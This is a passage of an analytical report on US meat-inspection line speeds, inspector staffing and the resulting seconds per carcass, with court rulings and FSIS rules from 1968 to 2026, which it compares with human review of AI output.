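# Line speed in US meat inspection and the human checking of AI output

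## What a federal meat inspector must do, and why the comparison with AI is made

Line speed is the rate at which carcasses pass a point on a slaughter line. Poultry plants measure it in birds per minute, and hog and cattle plants measure it in head per hour. US federal law requires a government inspector to examine each carcass, and the inspector does so while the line moves, so a faster line leaves less time for each examination. The company chooses the speed, up to whatever limit the Department of Agriculture (USDA) has set.

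Since the late 1990s, USDA has allowed some plants to run faster with fewer inspectors on the line, and has assigned part of the first check to company employees. USDA and the industry say these lines are safe, while unions and consumer groups say nobody can inspect properly at that speed. They have argued about it for more than 25 years, including in court, and there is little data that would settle the dispute.

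An artificial intelligence (AI) program can deny insurance claims or write software far faster than anyone can read the results, yet a person often has to approve each item before it takes effect. That person is in roughly the same position as a meat inspector, checking items that arrive at a rate someone else chose. Meat inspection is an attractive precedent because it has a century of statutes, court rulings and staffing tables behind it. It could also be misleading, depending largely on what the inspector's job consists of.

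### The line and the people on it

A poultry line is an overhead conveyor. Workers hang live birds by the legs from shackles, and the conveyor carries the birds through stunning, bleeding, scalding and plucking, then past machines that open each bird and remove its organs (evisceration). The carcass then goes into a chiller. Hogs and cattle move similarly along a rail, but people do more of the cutting, and the head and internal organs (viscera) need separate inspection.

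For most of the past century, inspectors examined carcasses by sight, touch and smell. Lostroh and Albin described the routine in *Inspectors Have Seconds to Spot Disease on Production Lines*, a 2011 report for the student journalism project News21. On a chicken, inspectors check the outside for tumors, bruises, lesions and broken limbs, and the inside for scabs, fluid in the air sacs and enlarged kidneys. On cattle, inspectors at one station commonly cut into the cheek muscles and study the lymph nodes of the head. Others further along open and feel the organs for cysts and parasites, and those at the last station search the hanging half-carcass for feces. A carcass with nothing wrong receives the USDA mark. Inspectors hold a doubtful hog or steer for a veterinarian, and nothing unfit for food leaves the plant as food.

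None of this reveals bacteria, so a bird that looks perfect to an inspector can still carry *Salmonella*. Much of the later dispute depends on that fact.

Online inspectors, who are federal employees of USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), examine every carcass from fixed places on the line. Offline inspectors, also federal, move around the plant. Open Casebook's summary of the 2015 poultry case *Food & Water Watch, Inc v. Vilsack* lists their duties as checking compliance with food safety rules, verifying sanitation and collecting samples for testing. The agency uses those tests to find bacteria that online inspectors cannot detect.

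Company sorters are plant employees who remove or trim defective carcasses before the federal inspector sees them. In the older poultry systems, the online inspectors did this work themselves and told plant employees what to trim. Under the New Poultry Inspection System, which USDA created in 2014 and plants may choose to join, the sorters go first and an online inspector stands at the end of the line, just before the chiller. FSIS's proposed rule *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (February 2026) states that this line can run faster because plant employees have already sorted, washed and trimmed the carcasses, so each one is more likely to pass.

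The inspector in charge, who ranks above the online inspectors, is the federal official who can order the plant to slow down. The livestock regulation, in FindLaw's text as of January 2025, allows such an order if the plant is preparing or presenting the carcasses badly at the higher speed, or if the health of the particular animals calls for a more extensive inspection. The 2026 poultry proposal adds a loss of process control, FSIS's term for a food safety system that no longer controls hazards consistently. These grounds all concern the carcasses or the plant, so an inspector who simply finds the permitted speed too fast for healthy, well-presented animals has no obvious ground to invoke.

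### What "inspection" means in law

Two statutes create the inspector's duty. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, which Congress passed in 1906 and re-enacted in 1907, requires government inspectors to examine livestock before slaughter and to make a post-mortem "examination and inspection" of the carcasses and their parts. The Poultry Products Inspection Act of 1957 requires post-mortem inspection of "the carcass of each bird processed". Neither statute defines "inspection" or limits line speed.

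For decades nobody needed a definition, but in the mid-1990s FSIS decided that its inspection method had two faults. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes both in the opening pages of *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000), the first of its two rulings. The first fault was that inspectors spent their days on visible defects, while the serious risk came from bacteria they could not see. The second was that plants had little reason to catch bad carcasses themselves, because federal staff would do it. In 1996 the agency required every plant to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a system in which the company identifies the steps where contamination can enter and controls them. The agency then designed a pilot to fit that system.

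In the pilot's first form, company employees alone separated normal carcasses from abnormal ones. Federal staff watched the employees work (oversight) and examined a random sample of carcasses that had already passed (verification). Testing began in three plants in September 1999, with tentative start dates for eighteen more. A group of inspectors, their union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), and a consumer organisation sued. They lost in the district court, which thought the word "inspection" was loose enough to allow the plan.

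On appeal, the government argued that a federal employee inspects a carcass by watching a plant worker examine it, and that every carcass is therefore inspected because the federal employee sees each one go by. The three judges unanimously rejected this argument. They reasoned that an undefined word keeps its ordinary meaning, and that in ordinary English a person can observe something without inspecting it, as a foreman may observe widgets on an assembly line. Inspection also requires close attention and critical appraisal. The court compared the government's reading to calling umpires pitchers because they watch others throw. Both statutes also require a federal inspector, not a private employee, to decide whether each carcass is fit or unfit. The court concluded that federal staff under the pilot were "inspecting people not carcasses".

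USDA kept the pilot but put federal inspectors back on the line, and the same union challenged the revised version before the D.C. Circuit in *American Federation of Gov. Employees v. Veneman* (2002). In the eleven participating poultry plants, a "carcass inspector" stood at the end of each line and examined every bird after company employees had eviscerated, sorted, washed and trimmed it. In the three hog plants, federal inspectors at up to three fixed positions examined the head, viscera and carcass of every animal. Other federal staff continued to verify the plants' own controls.

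Federal inspectors were looking at carcasses again, but the union now complained that they weren't looking closely or critically enough for it to count as inspection. Judge Randolph, who wrote both this opinion and the first, borrowed an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule that no vehicle may enter the park. Such a rule can be clear about one object and unclear about another. Similarly, "inspection" clearly excludes watching other people inspect, but the word is much less clear about how thorough a federal inspector's own examination has to be. The court gave some weight to USDA's experience on that question, but not the stronger deference that courts then gave to formal rules, because the agency had redesigned the pilot without a new rulemaking.

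The court upheld the redesign because inspectors were examining every carcass and nothing in the statutes forbade company employees to remove some of the bad ones first. It also accepted USDA's case for higher line speeds, reasoning that sorting leaves fewer defective carcasses for the inspector to find. But it warned that this was a test program and that a similar permanent rule might fare differently. In AFGE's *Court Okays Pilot Food Inspection Model for Now*, the union's president said that USDA "may have won this battle" but might still lose the war.

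Two court challenges to FSIS's permanent inspection systems have failed. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Vilsack* (2016), the D.C. Circuit rejected the union's challenge to the poultry system for lack of standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. The court did not decide whether the system complies with the poultry statute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did rule on the merits of a hog system in *Center for Food Safety v. Perdue* (2022). The plaintiffs argued that halving the number of online inspectors and lifting the speed limit left each inspector about half the time to appraise a carcass. The judge answered that the meat statute sets no particular inspection speed, that FSIS had explained from its pilot why inspectors could work effectively on faster lines, and that federal veterinarians could still slow the lines.

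The courts have insisted that a federal inspector look at every carcass, but have mostly let the agency decide how long the inspector gets. This is understandable, because a judge can establish from the documents whether a federal inspector stands at the line. How many seconds an inspector needs to spot a diseased bird is an empirical question, and a court reviewing an agency's rule asks only whether the agency had a reasonable basis for its answer.

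### Review time per item

FSIS seems not to have kept a record of how many seconds inspectors had for each carcass, so anyone who wants the figure has to calculate it. When Lostroh and Albin asked for it, a staff member replied by email that operations varied too much to give one, and later added, "I am not aware that FSIS 'tracks' this information."

Where several reviewers share a stream of items, each taking an equal part of it, the calculation is short:

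Review time per item, in seconds = (number of reviewers × 60) ÷ items per minute

Suppose four people share a line that delivers 100 items a minute, and each item is checked by one person. Each item can have 2.4 seconds. If the line speeds up to 150 items a minute, the time falls to 1.6 seconds. If the line stays at 100 but two of the four people leave, it falls to 1.2 seconds. If both happen, it falls to 0.8 seconds, a third of the original. Public argument tends to focus on line speed, but removing reviewers also reduces the time available for each item, and this change can't be seen by watching the conveyor.

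USDA's older staffing rules for cattle, as given in FindLaw's text of the regulation, set the number of inspectors at each station according to line speed. With one common way of presenting the heads, a plant may slaughter up to 216 steers an hour with a single inspector at the carcass station, who has just under 17 seconds for each animal. At 217 an hour, the plant needs a second carcass inspector, which gives each inspector about 33 seconds per animal. At the top rate of 390 an hour, still with two carcass inspectors, each has about 18 seconds.

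The same regulation also adjusts the limit for how far the inspector has to walk. A lone inspector on a market-hog line, working without a mirror, may inspect up to 140 hogs an hour if the walking between stations comes to no more than five feet per animal. If it comes to nearly 100 feet, the limit is 78. The tables are based on what one person can do in a minute, even if that means slowing the line.

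As written, the poultry rules follow the same principle. FSIS says the maximum speed for each system reflects how long an inspector needs to carry out the online procedures, and the 2026 proposal would write that idea into the definition of maximum line speed. Critics believe the speed is set first and inspectors have to work within the time it allows. A good test is where FSIS got its figure for the necessary time. For the fastest chicken lines, it came from experience in the pilot plants, where the agency judged that online inspectors had managed an effective inspection at 175 birds a minute.

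The formula gives only an average. It assumes that reviewers divide the items evenly and never look away. If the people at one station instead divide the tasks, with each doing one thing to every animal, each person has less time per animal than the formula suggests. That may be why the cattle inspectors who spoke to Lostroh and Albin reported times of six to 20 seconds, when dividing the animals equally at the top legal speed would give each inspector at the head station about 46 seconds.

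The formula also doesn't show how much time is enough, and the people doing the job disagree about it. Delmer Jones, a federal chicken inspector for 44 years, told the same reporters that catching everything at line speed was "completely impossible", and compared it to examining a plane as it touches down and takes off again. John McConnaughhay, a veterinarian and supervisor in Nebraska, thought the time adequate. Both could be right, since Jones was talking about chickens, at under two seconds each, and McConnaughhay about cattle.

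### From carcasses to automated output

Automated output here means any item that a machine produces with little or no human work on that item, and that a person then has to accept or reject. It can be a denied insurance claim, a block of code or a paragraph of text. AI models produce a growing share of it, though a simple rule-based program can produce it too. A carcass does not fit this definition well. It comes off a largely mechanised line, but no model has predicted or decided anything about it. The comparison is made because the meat inspector is in a similar position to the person who checks automated output.

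The argument that meat inspection is a warning for AI rests on four claims:

1. The time for each carcass fell as lines sped up and inspectors left them.
2. With less time, inspectors missed more defects.
3. The producer controlled the pace.
4. People who check AI output work under the same conditions.

The argument depends on all of them. For example, if the time fell but the misses did not rise, the meat record would support quick checking.

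The drop in inspection time per bird is the easiest point to establish, because it can be calculated from public line speeds and staffing rules. Its effect is harder to judge because the inspector's task has also changed. An inspector who once sorted, directed the trimming and made the final judgment may now make only the final judgment, on a carcass that company employees have already sorted and trimmed. A drop from two seconds to one therefore does not quite halve the care each bird receives. Whether those employees do the work as well as federal inspectors did, and whether they have the same incentives, are separate questions.

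Evidence about missed defects is much harder to find. The relevant measure is the miss rate, the share of defective items that a reviewer passes. To find it, someone must slowly re-examine carcasses that passed. Counting the defects that inspectors find is not enough. If an inspector on a faster line condemns fewer birds, the sorters may have already removed the bad ones, or the inspector may be failing to see them. A higher miss rate on the line may also do no harm overall. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenges to the new poultry system because the plaintiffs had not shown that weaker online inspection would outweigh the extra offline inspection that came with it.

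Control of the pace is the power to decide how fast items reach the reviewer, and to slow or stop them. In a slaughterhouse, the company and the government share this power. The company picks a speed, USDA caps it in most systems, and the inspector in charge can reduce it on the grounds described above. The inspector's power to slow the line does not fully solve the problem of speed, because a power that inspectors rarely use gives them more time for only a few inspections. Control over the pace of checking AI output varies widely between workplaces, and in some of them no one has the authority of an inspector in charge.

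The analogy is weakest when it compares working conditions. Carcasses spoil, so the line has a physical reason to keep moving, but code and claims can wait overnight. If a reviewer has only seconds for each, someone has chosen that pace. The defects also differ. A trained inspector can see a tumor or a smear of feces on the surface of a carcass, while an error in a fluent paragraph may be undetectable until the reader looks up the source. In this respect the AI reviewer is arguably worse off than the inspector, and may be more like an inspector whom USDA has asked to look for *Salmonella*, which can't be seen with the naked eye.

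Reviewers of automated output are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own check would have shown it to be wrong. This hazard has no exact counterpart on the slaughter line. Suppose a claims reviewer has the whole file open and would have approved the claim without the software, but signs a denial because the software recommends it. Hurry makes this more likely, but whereas a rushed inspector fails to see a tumor, the claims reviewer had the facts in view and deferred to the software, so more time per file might not help. The closest equivalent in a meat plant is the inspector's knowledge that company sorters have already checked the carcass, which could encourage similar trust, though in people rather than a machine.

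The ruling in *Glickman* is not about speed, but it applies to AI with little adjustment. The D.C. Circuit held that, under the inspection statutes, supervising a checker is not the same as checking. Organisations that use AI face a similar choice when there is too much output to read. They can have people examine the output, or have people examine a report on how some other process examined it, perhaps along with a random sample. USDA's first pilot took the second approach. That may have been good policy, given that the agency wanted its staff free to look for bacteria, and the court did not hold otherwise, but it held that the agency could not call the arrangement inspection of each carcass.

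## Chicken plants: from about three seconds a bird to a third of a second

USDA filmed its poultry inspectors at work, timed them, and published the results in June 1968 in *Efficiency in Poultry Evisceration and Inspection Operations*, an Agricultural Research Service report by the industrial engineer Rex Childs. On the four-inspector line then common in the big producing areas, an inspector needed three seconds for each bird. Some inspectors now have about a third of a second, and a rule that FSIS proposed in February 2026 would let many more plants run that fast.

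### The 1968 time study

The researchers chose eight lines in seven plants on the Delmarva Peninsula, a poultry region on the East Coast. The lines ran at 1,000 to 8,000 birds an hour, with one to six federal inspectors on each. The researchers picked inspectors who had good technique and seemed unlikely to mind the camera, and timed at least ten consecutive inspections by each. A supervisor then re-examined the same birds, and the researchers discarded footage of any inadequate inspection.

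In 1968, inspectors examined each bird by touch as well as by sight. An inspector gripped the bird's leg to feel for bone disease, turned the carcass to see the outside, and tipped it forward to look into the body cavity. The inspector then felt the liver between thumb and forefinger and rolled the other organs over to look for lesions. A plant employee called a trimmer stood alongside, cutting off bad parts and recording why the inspector had condemned a bird, which left the inspector more time for decisions.

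The basic time for this ranged from 0.041 to 0.051 minutes, or about 2.5 to 3.1 seconds. Most of the variation came from the layout of the line. Where three inspectors stood side by side, for example, each took every third bird and had to reach 18 inches for it. Childs then added a little time for condemning birds and for signalling to the trimmer. The final rates were between 18.5 and 22.7 birds a minute for each inspector. On the four-inspector line, the rate was 20 birds a minute for each inspector, so the line could run at 80.

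Childs offered these figures as guidelines because he thought plants differed too much for a single national rate to be practical. In his view, a highly skilled inspector should be able to beat a good rate easily, an average inspector should be able to keep it up all day, and a less dexterous inspector should be able to reach it with extra effort. He also warned that an inspector with too few birds gets bored or distracted, and that one whose line runs too fast "just does not have time to inspect properly".

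Childs based that warning on USDA's long experience of poultry inspection, not on an experiment. The researchers timed inspections that a supervisor had accepted. Finding the minimum safe time would have required speeding up a line until inspectors began missing diseased birds, which the researchers did not do. Three seconds is therefore how long competent inspectors took to do the required examination in 1968. A shorter look might have caught nearly as much, but the study didn't test that.

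### Four inspectors, then one

The fastest of the older inspection systems for chickens is the Streamlined Inspection System (SIS). Four online inspectors share a line that may run at up to 140 birds a minute, so each inspects 35 birds a minute, or one every 1.71 seconds. That is 43 percent less time than the three seconds of 1968, although federal inspectors under SIS still do the sorting themselves. Better equipment may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it, since even the most efficient layout in the 1968 study allowed 2.6 seconds a bird.

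FSIS next changed the number of inspectors. In 1997 it developed the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project (HIMP), the pilot that led to the *Glickman* and *Veneman* rulings. The project was named after the hazard-control system that the agency had just made compulsory. Twenty chicken plants, five turkey plants and five hog plants eventually took part. After the first court ruling, each chicken line had a single federal inspector and could run at up to 175 birds a minute. At that speed the inspector had 0.34 seconds a bird.

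FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014) turned the pilot into a permanent option, the New Poultry Inspection System (NPIS). The rule cut the online inspectors to one per line and provided one offline inspector per line per shift. It also replaced the federal standards for the finished product with a requirement that plants keep records showing their birds are fit to sell as ready to cook. The maximum speed stayed at 140 birds a minute, which leaves the online inspector 0.43 seconds per bird.

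The table gives the time per bird at the top speed of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Birds per minute on the line | Online inspectors | Seconds per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-inspector line in the 1968 study | 80 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Streamlined Inspection System | 140 | 4 | 1.71 |
| New Poultry Inspection System, standard limit | 140 | 1 | 0.43 |
| HIMP pilot, line-speed waivers and 2026 proposal | 175 | 1 | 0.34 |

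Switching from SIS to the new system at the same line speed cut inspection time per bird by three quarters, or 1.29 seconds. Raising the speed from 140 to 175 birds a minute cuts the remaining time by a fifth, or less than a tenth of a second. If FSIS had kept four inspectors on the line and let it run at 175, each bird would have had 1.37 seconds of inspection, more than three times what it gets from one inspector at 140.

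The political fight in 2014 was largely about line speed. FSIS had proposed 175 birds a minute for every plant that joined the new system, but it dropped the increase from the final rule. In *USDA Finalizes Poultry Inspection Modernization Rule* (2014), the National Chicken Council, the chicken producers' trade association, complained that "politics have trumped sound science" and pointed to 15 years of data from the pilot. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that campaigns for poultry workers, also saw political pressure as the cause. Its *New federal poultry rule leaves processing lines unchanged* (2014) credited members of Congress, the public and advocacy groups, and called the result a partial victory. FSIS said that, after reading the comments, it decided to see first whether plants outside the pilot could keep control of their process while they adapted to the new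 system.

Keeping the lower line speed was a real victory for the plant's workers, since a faster line can mean more cuts and hangs per hour, but it did little to protect inspection time. The critics prevented a loss of 0.09 seconds a bird, while the same rule allowed a loss of 1.29 seconds. SPLC did object to handing most inspection to company employees, warning that it would make tainted chicken more likely. But a limit on line speed is much easier to campaign for than a staffing ratio, and the loss of inspection time was easy to miss because the figure of 140 birds a minute appears in both the old system and the new one.

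These figures are legal maximums, and many birds were inspected at other speeds. Another of the older systems has a limit of 91 birds a minute, and any plant can run below its limit. Still, one online inspector per line is now normal. According to FSIS, 148 of the 257 federally inspected chicken plants used the new system in 2024, and they slaughtered 94 percent of the country's young chickens, the class that includes nearly all chicken sold as meat.

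### What remains of the inspection

FSIS's answer to these figures is that company employees now sort, wash and trim the birds before the inspector sees them. The job has changed, and nobody could carry out even a small part of the old routine on every bird at today's fastest speeds. In 1968, reaching from one bird to the next took 0.36 to 0.60 seconds, before the examination began. At 175 birds a minute, the inspector has 0.34 seconds in total for each bird. An inspector at the end of a fast line can look at each carcass but can't handle more than a few of them.

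It is harder to say whether sorting makes up for the difference. The 1968 figures give little support to one version of USDA's argument, which is that inspectors save time because company employees now deal with the bad birds for them. On the four-inspector line, condemning birds and signalling for trims took up only 0.003 of the 0.050 minutes that Childs allowed per bird, or 6 percent. Inspectors spent the rest reaching for birds and examining them, and most of those birds were fine. If an inspector had to examine every bird as thoroughly as before, removing the bad ones beforehand would save very little time.

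A better version of the argument resembles the one that persuaded the D.C. Circuit in *Veneman*, that sorting leaves few diseased birds for the inspector to miss, so a brief final look may be enough. This is reasonable, but it makes the federal inspection depend on how well the company sorts. The inspector's time also no longer measures all the attention a bird gets. A plant might have enough sorters to give each bird several seconds, or it might have too few. FSIS says that plants under the new system considered how many trained sorters were available when they chose a line speed. This suggests that a shortage of sorters can keep a line slower, but the speed limit itself doesn't depend on the number of sorters.

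In return for the lost time, FSIS can move inspectors from the line to offline work, which it considers more useful for food safety. Offline inspectors take ten birds at a time and check them for visible feces and signs of blood poisoning, among other defects. FSIS thus gives up time on every bird to check a few more carefully, and the case for doing so is strongest for hazards that an online inspector can't see anyway.

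### The line-speed waivers

The plants from the pilot never had to slow down. When FSIS set the limit at 140 in 2014, it gave all 20 HIMP chicken plants waivers to keep running at up to 175, reasoning that their record showed they could do so safely. The regulation that permits such waivers lets FSIS suspend a rule "for limited periods" so that a plant can experiment with new procedures, equipment or processing techniques that might bring definite improvements.

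The rest of the industry wanted the same treatment. In September 2017 the National Chicken Council petitioned FSIS for a new waiver system that would let a plant run at any speed as long as it kept its process under control. FSIS denied the petition in January 2018, but said in the same letter that it already had a waiver procedure and would start considering requests from other chicken plants to run at up to 175 birds a minute.

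FSIS set out the terms that September in FSIS's *Petition To Permit Waivers of Maximum Line Speeds for Young Chicken Establishments* (2018). To qualify, a plant needed:

- at least a year under the new inspection system, in compliance with all its requirements;
- *Salmonella* results on its carcasses that met the federal performance standard;
- a clean recent record, with no public health alert or related enforcement action in the previous 120 days, and no citation for mishandling live birds;
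- evidence that the equipment or procedures that let it run faster would maintain or improve food safety.

A plant with a waiver had to routinely run at least one line above 140 birds a minute and tell the federal inspector when it was doing so. It also had to test for general bacterial contamination every day and for *Salmonella* at least weekly, and share the results with FSIS. The agency made the 20 original pilot plants requalify under the new terms, and 18 did.

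These conditions are fairly demanding, but they mostly concern the plant. A company could meet them all without anybody testing how many more defects its online inspector missed at 175 birds a minute than at 140. FSIS reviewed the results of its ten-bird offline checks at waiver plants, which could reveal visible defects that both the sorters and the inspector had missed. But these checks test the whole system, so a clean result can't show whether the inspector contributed to it.

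FSIS stopped taking waiver requests in March 2020, saying that it would soon have enough fast plants to judge the policy. Fifty plants held waivers when the agency revised the terms in 2022 and 2023, and 49 of them received revised waivers. By 2024, closures and revocations had reduced the number to 44. These plants averaged 70 million birds a year each and together produced 33 percent of the country's young chickens. Several plants in the program chose to run below top speed, at between 140 and 160 birds a minute. At 160, the inspector has 0.375 seconds to inspect each bird.

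The revised terms came out of a lawsuit. In July 2020 the United Food and Commercial Workers, a union representing many poultry workers, sued over the waivers in federal court in Washington. It argued that FSIS had acted arbitrarily by ignoring the danger to plant workers from faster lines, and should have given the public notice and a chance to comment. In January 2022 the court let FSIS take the waivers back for review. The agency then required the plants to submit worker safety data every month for an outside study. The case ended in April 2023 without a ruling on the union's claims.

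FSIS published that study, the Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation (PULSE), in January 2025. The researchers visited plants, interviewed workers and measured the physical strain of their jobs. According to FSIS's summary, 40 percent of the workers reported pain from their work, but those at faster plants did not report it more often. The risk of muscle and joint injury was associated with piece rate, the number of chicken parts a worker handles per minute. Piece rates were similar at fast and slow plants, partly because the faster plants assigned more workers to the job.

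The study, which has become a large part of the case for faster lines, was about injuries to plant workers. It did not measure how well federal inspectors see defects. FSIS now argues that its authority over working conditions in a slaughterhouse covers only its own inspectors, although its main study of working conditions was about plant workers.

PULSE's central finding is that a faster line need not increase the load on a worker if the company adds enough people, because the load depends on the number of pieces each worker handles. This may be a reason to worry about the online inspector, the one person on an NPIS line whose station doesn't get more staff when the line speeds up. The inspector's piece rate was 35 birds a minute under SIS. It rose to 140 when the other three inspectors left, and it reaches 175 in a plant that runs at the full speed its waiver allows. PULSE studied muscles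 and joints, and its results don't carry over directly to eyesight and attention, but its reasoning is still grounds to ask whether the higher piece rate overloads the inspector.

### The 2026 proposal

The proposal of February 2026 followed an earlier attempt to make 175 birds a minute the general limit. USDA drew up a rule during Donald Trump's first term, and the Biden administration withdrew it. *Victory for Poultry Workers*, a statement by Debbie Berkowitz of the National Employment Law Project, welcomed the withdrawal and called 175 birds a minute "breakneck".

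The new proposal would let any chicken plant in the NPIS run at up to 175 birds a minute without a waiver. It would also raise the limit for turkeys from 55 to 60, cutting the inspector's time per bird from 1.09 seconds to one second. FSIS acknowledges that its data for the turkey increase are limited because they come from a single plant. USDA (2026) presented the changes, along with a companion rule for pork, as a way to lower food costs and remove outdated barriers for processors.

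FSIS expects between 23 and 85 more chicken plants to speed up, and its middle estimate of the net benefit is $184 million a year. Plants running some lines above 140 birds a minute, including those that already have waivers, would then slaughter about 55 percent of the country's young chickens at the low end and about 85 percent at the high end.

The current regulation doesn't say which part of the line the speed limit covers, and the agency has been inconsistent about it. The proposal would define maximum line speed by the time an inspector needs, and would also apply the limit at the point where the federal inspector stands, which is where inspectors in charge have usually measured it.

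This is close in principle to what Childs did in 1968, when he started from the inspector's task and worked out how fast the line could go. But Childs broke the task into its motions and published a time for each one, while FSIS bases its case for 175 birds a minute on its own judgment of how inspectors performed in the pilot. To show that plants can run that fast safely, it adds *Salmonella* results and violation records from waiver plants. Those are relevant to whether the chicken is safe to eat, but much less relevant to how long a person needs to notice a tumor. A definition based on an inspector's abilities ought to rest on some measurement of them.

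FSIS would also no longer require a plant to have a year's experience in the system, a clean recent record or good *Salmonella* results before going above 140. The plant would have to reassess its food safety plan first, and it would still have to test its birds for bacteria as every NPIS plant does. But it would no longer have to take part in the extra testing program, in which waiver plants share their results with the agency. FSIS considers the conditions unnecessary because it has concluded that plants can control their process at higher speeds. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the plants that produced the reassuring data had met the conditions. The agency replies that those plants are similar in size and operation to the ones likely to speed up next, which is true but doesn't show that their safety records are similar.

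The proposal replaces the conditions with reliance on the inspector in charge, who could order a plant to slow down at any point in the slaughter process. FSIS gives the example of a plant with recurring *Salmonella* positives or repeated enforcement actions. The waivers required a plant to show a good record before it could speed up. The proposal would drop that requirement and leave an official to step in if things went wrong, which depends more on one person's willingness to interrupt production.

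The agency's summaries make this power sound broader than it is in the proposed text. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) says that the inspector in charge can require a slower speed "whenever carcass-by-carcass inspection cannot be adequately performed". The proposed regulation allows this only for poor presentation, the health of the flock or a loss of process control, so it doesn't cover a line that is simply too fast for the inspector. The final rule could fix this by adding a few words.

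The industry's case is mainly about competition. The National Chicken Council says in *NCC Submits Comments Supporting USDA Proposal to Increase Chicken Line Speeds* (2026) that the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada have no mandatory caps and still maintain their food safety standards. FSIS describes the EU similarly, with the Netherlands as the one exception, and asks whether the United States should go beyond 175 birds a minute or adopt the European model. The comparison would be more useful if it included the number of inspectors, because a country with no speed limit and several inspectors on each line could easily give every bird more time than the United States does. In its full submission (National Chicken Council, 2026), the council also defends the pilot as a success that improved food safety with fewer resources.

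Opponents have focused on speed and on the workers. The Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) oppose the increases for both chickens and turkeys. The Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future (2026) argues that a 25 percent increase would worsen conditions for workers who already have trouble protecting themselves. It cites a 2021 study in which line workers knew that sharpening their knives or adjusting their posture could prevent injuries but felt that the pace left no time for either. The center's comment is mainly about workers' health, but it also says the increase has serious implications for food safety.

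The comment period closed on April 20, 2026. In July Mindy Brashears, the head of food safety at USDA, discussed plans to finalize the line-speed rules in an interview with the farm news service Agri-Pulse (Johnson, *Meet USDA's top food safety official, Mindy Brashears*). The National Chicken Council's *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026) also described a final rule as the next step. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) has to review a rule of this size before publication. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) listed no FSIS rule on September 8, so the agency had either not yet sent this one or already had it back. There seems to have been no news of a final rule by early December, although one may have been issued. FSIS has said that the existing waivers will stay in force until the rulemaking is over.

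## Pork plants: letting the company choose the speed

Pork plants are the clearest American case of producers setting the pace for the people who check their product. Even the fastest chicken plants have a line speed limit, but in 2019 USDA removed the limit for pork plants that joined a new inspection system. Each company could then decide how fast the federal inspectors in its plants had to work. A court restored the limit in 2021 for reasons unrelated to inspection, and in February 2026 FSIS proposed to remove it again.

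### Seven inspectors for 1,106 hogs an hour

Under the traditional rules, a plant that wants to slaughter market hogs (young pigs raised for meat) faster needs more federal inspectors. FSIS's *Extent and time of post-mortem inspection; post-mortem inspection staffing standards* has a table of the maximum line speed for each number of inspectors. With three online inspectors, one each for heads, viscera and carcasses, a line may run at up to 506 hogs an hour. The limit rises to 859 with five inspectors and 1,106 with seven, which is the cap because the table ends there.

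Every hog passes all three stations, so the useful measure is inspector-seconds per hog, the combined time the online inspectors have for each one. The calculation is the same as for chickens, but with hourly speeds. Seven inspectors at 1,106 hogs an hour have 22.8 seconds for each hog, three at 506 have 21.3, and five at 859 have 21.0. A market hog gets at least about 21 seconds at every speed in the table. A company could speed up only if the government sent more inspectors.

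The inspectors needed much of that time for manual work. FSIS's *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2025) describes how they traditionally looked for signs of disease by cutting open the lymph nodes under the jaw and feeling other nodes in the viscera. At top speed, three inspectors worked on heads, three on viscera and one on carcasses. If the inspectors at the head and viscera stations shared the hogs equally, each had 9.8 seconds per hog, while the carcass inspector had 3.3.

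### The 2019 system

FSIS's *Modernization of Swine Slaughter Inspection* (2019) created the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS), which market-hog plants may choose to join. Company sorters remove unfit animals before federal inspectors examine the live hogs. After slaughter, the sorters trim and mark defects, and under the 2019 rule they also took over cutting lymph nodes and feeling viscera. FSIS assigns each line up to three online inspectors and up to two offline inspectors. The rule also let a plant run its line at any speed, as long as it could maintain process control.

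The table shows what this did to federal inspection time. The last two rows use speeds from trials that began in 2022.

| Arrangement | Hogs per hour | Online inspectors | Inspector-seconds per hog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional inspection, top speed | 1,106 | 7 | 22.8 |
| NSIS at the old cap | 1,106 | 3 | 9.8 |
| NSIS, average speed in the trials | 1,276 | 3 | 8.5 |
| NSIS, highest speed in the trials | 1,450 | 3 | 7.4 |

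As in the chicken plants, removing inspectors reduced the inspection time per hog far more than speeding up the line. Removing four inspectors cut 13 seconds of inspectors' time per hog, and going from 1,106 to 1,450 hogs an hour cuts another 2.3. FSIS would need slightly more than nine inspectors to restore the old 22.8 seconds per hog at 1,450 an hour.

All 13 of the lost seconds came from inspecting the heads and viscera. With one inspector at each station and the line at the old cap, the carcass inspector still has 3.3 seconds, but the time for the head and for the viscera has dropped from 9.8 seconds each to 3.3. Much of the lost time had gone to cutting and feeling, which company sorters now do. This makes the reduction easier to defend than the one in chicken plants, where a single inspector has less than half a second for the whole bird.

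FSIS expected most of the 2019 rule's benefits to come from greater efficiency, which it estimated would save the industry about $87.6 million a year. It estimated the health benefits at $9.3 million a year, with a range from a loss of $6.3 million to a gain of $24.6 million.

The agency did not set a new limit because it thought plants already faced practical ones. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026) lists equipment, the size and condition of the animals, and space in the cooler, where most carcasses must chill before further processing. The pilot gives this view some support. Its five hog plants chose their own speeds, and in 2013 they ran at an estimated 885 to 1,295 hogs an hour. Their average was 1,099, just under the cap that applied elsewhere.

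But these limits all concern what the plant can handle. A company that buys better machinery and a bigger cooler can run faster, but its inspectors need just as long to inspect each hog. The 2013 average also weakens FSIS's claim that the pilot showed inspectors working effectively above 1,106 hogs an hour, because much of the pilot's experience must have come from slower lines.

### A ruling about workers

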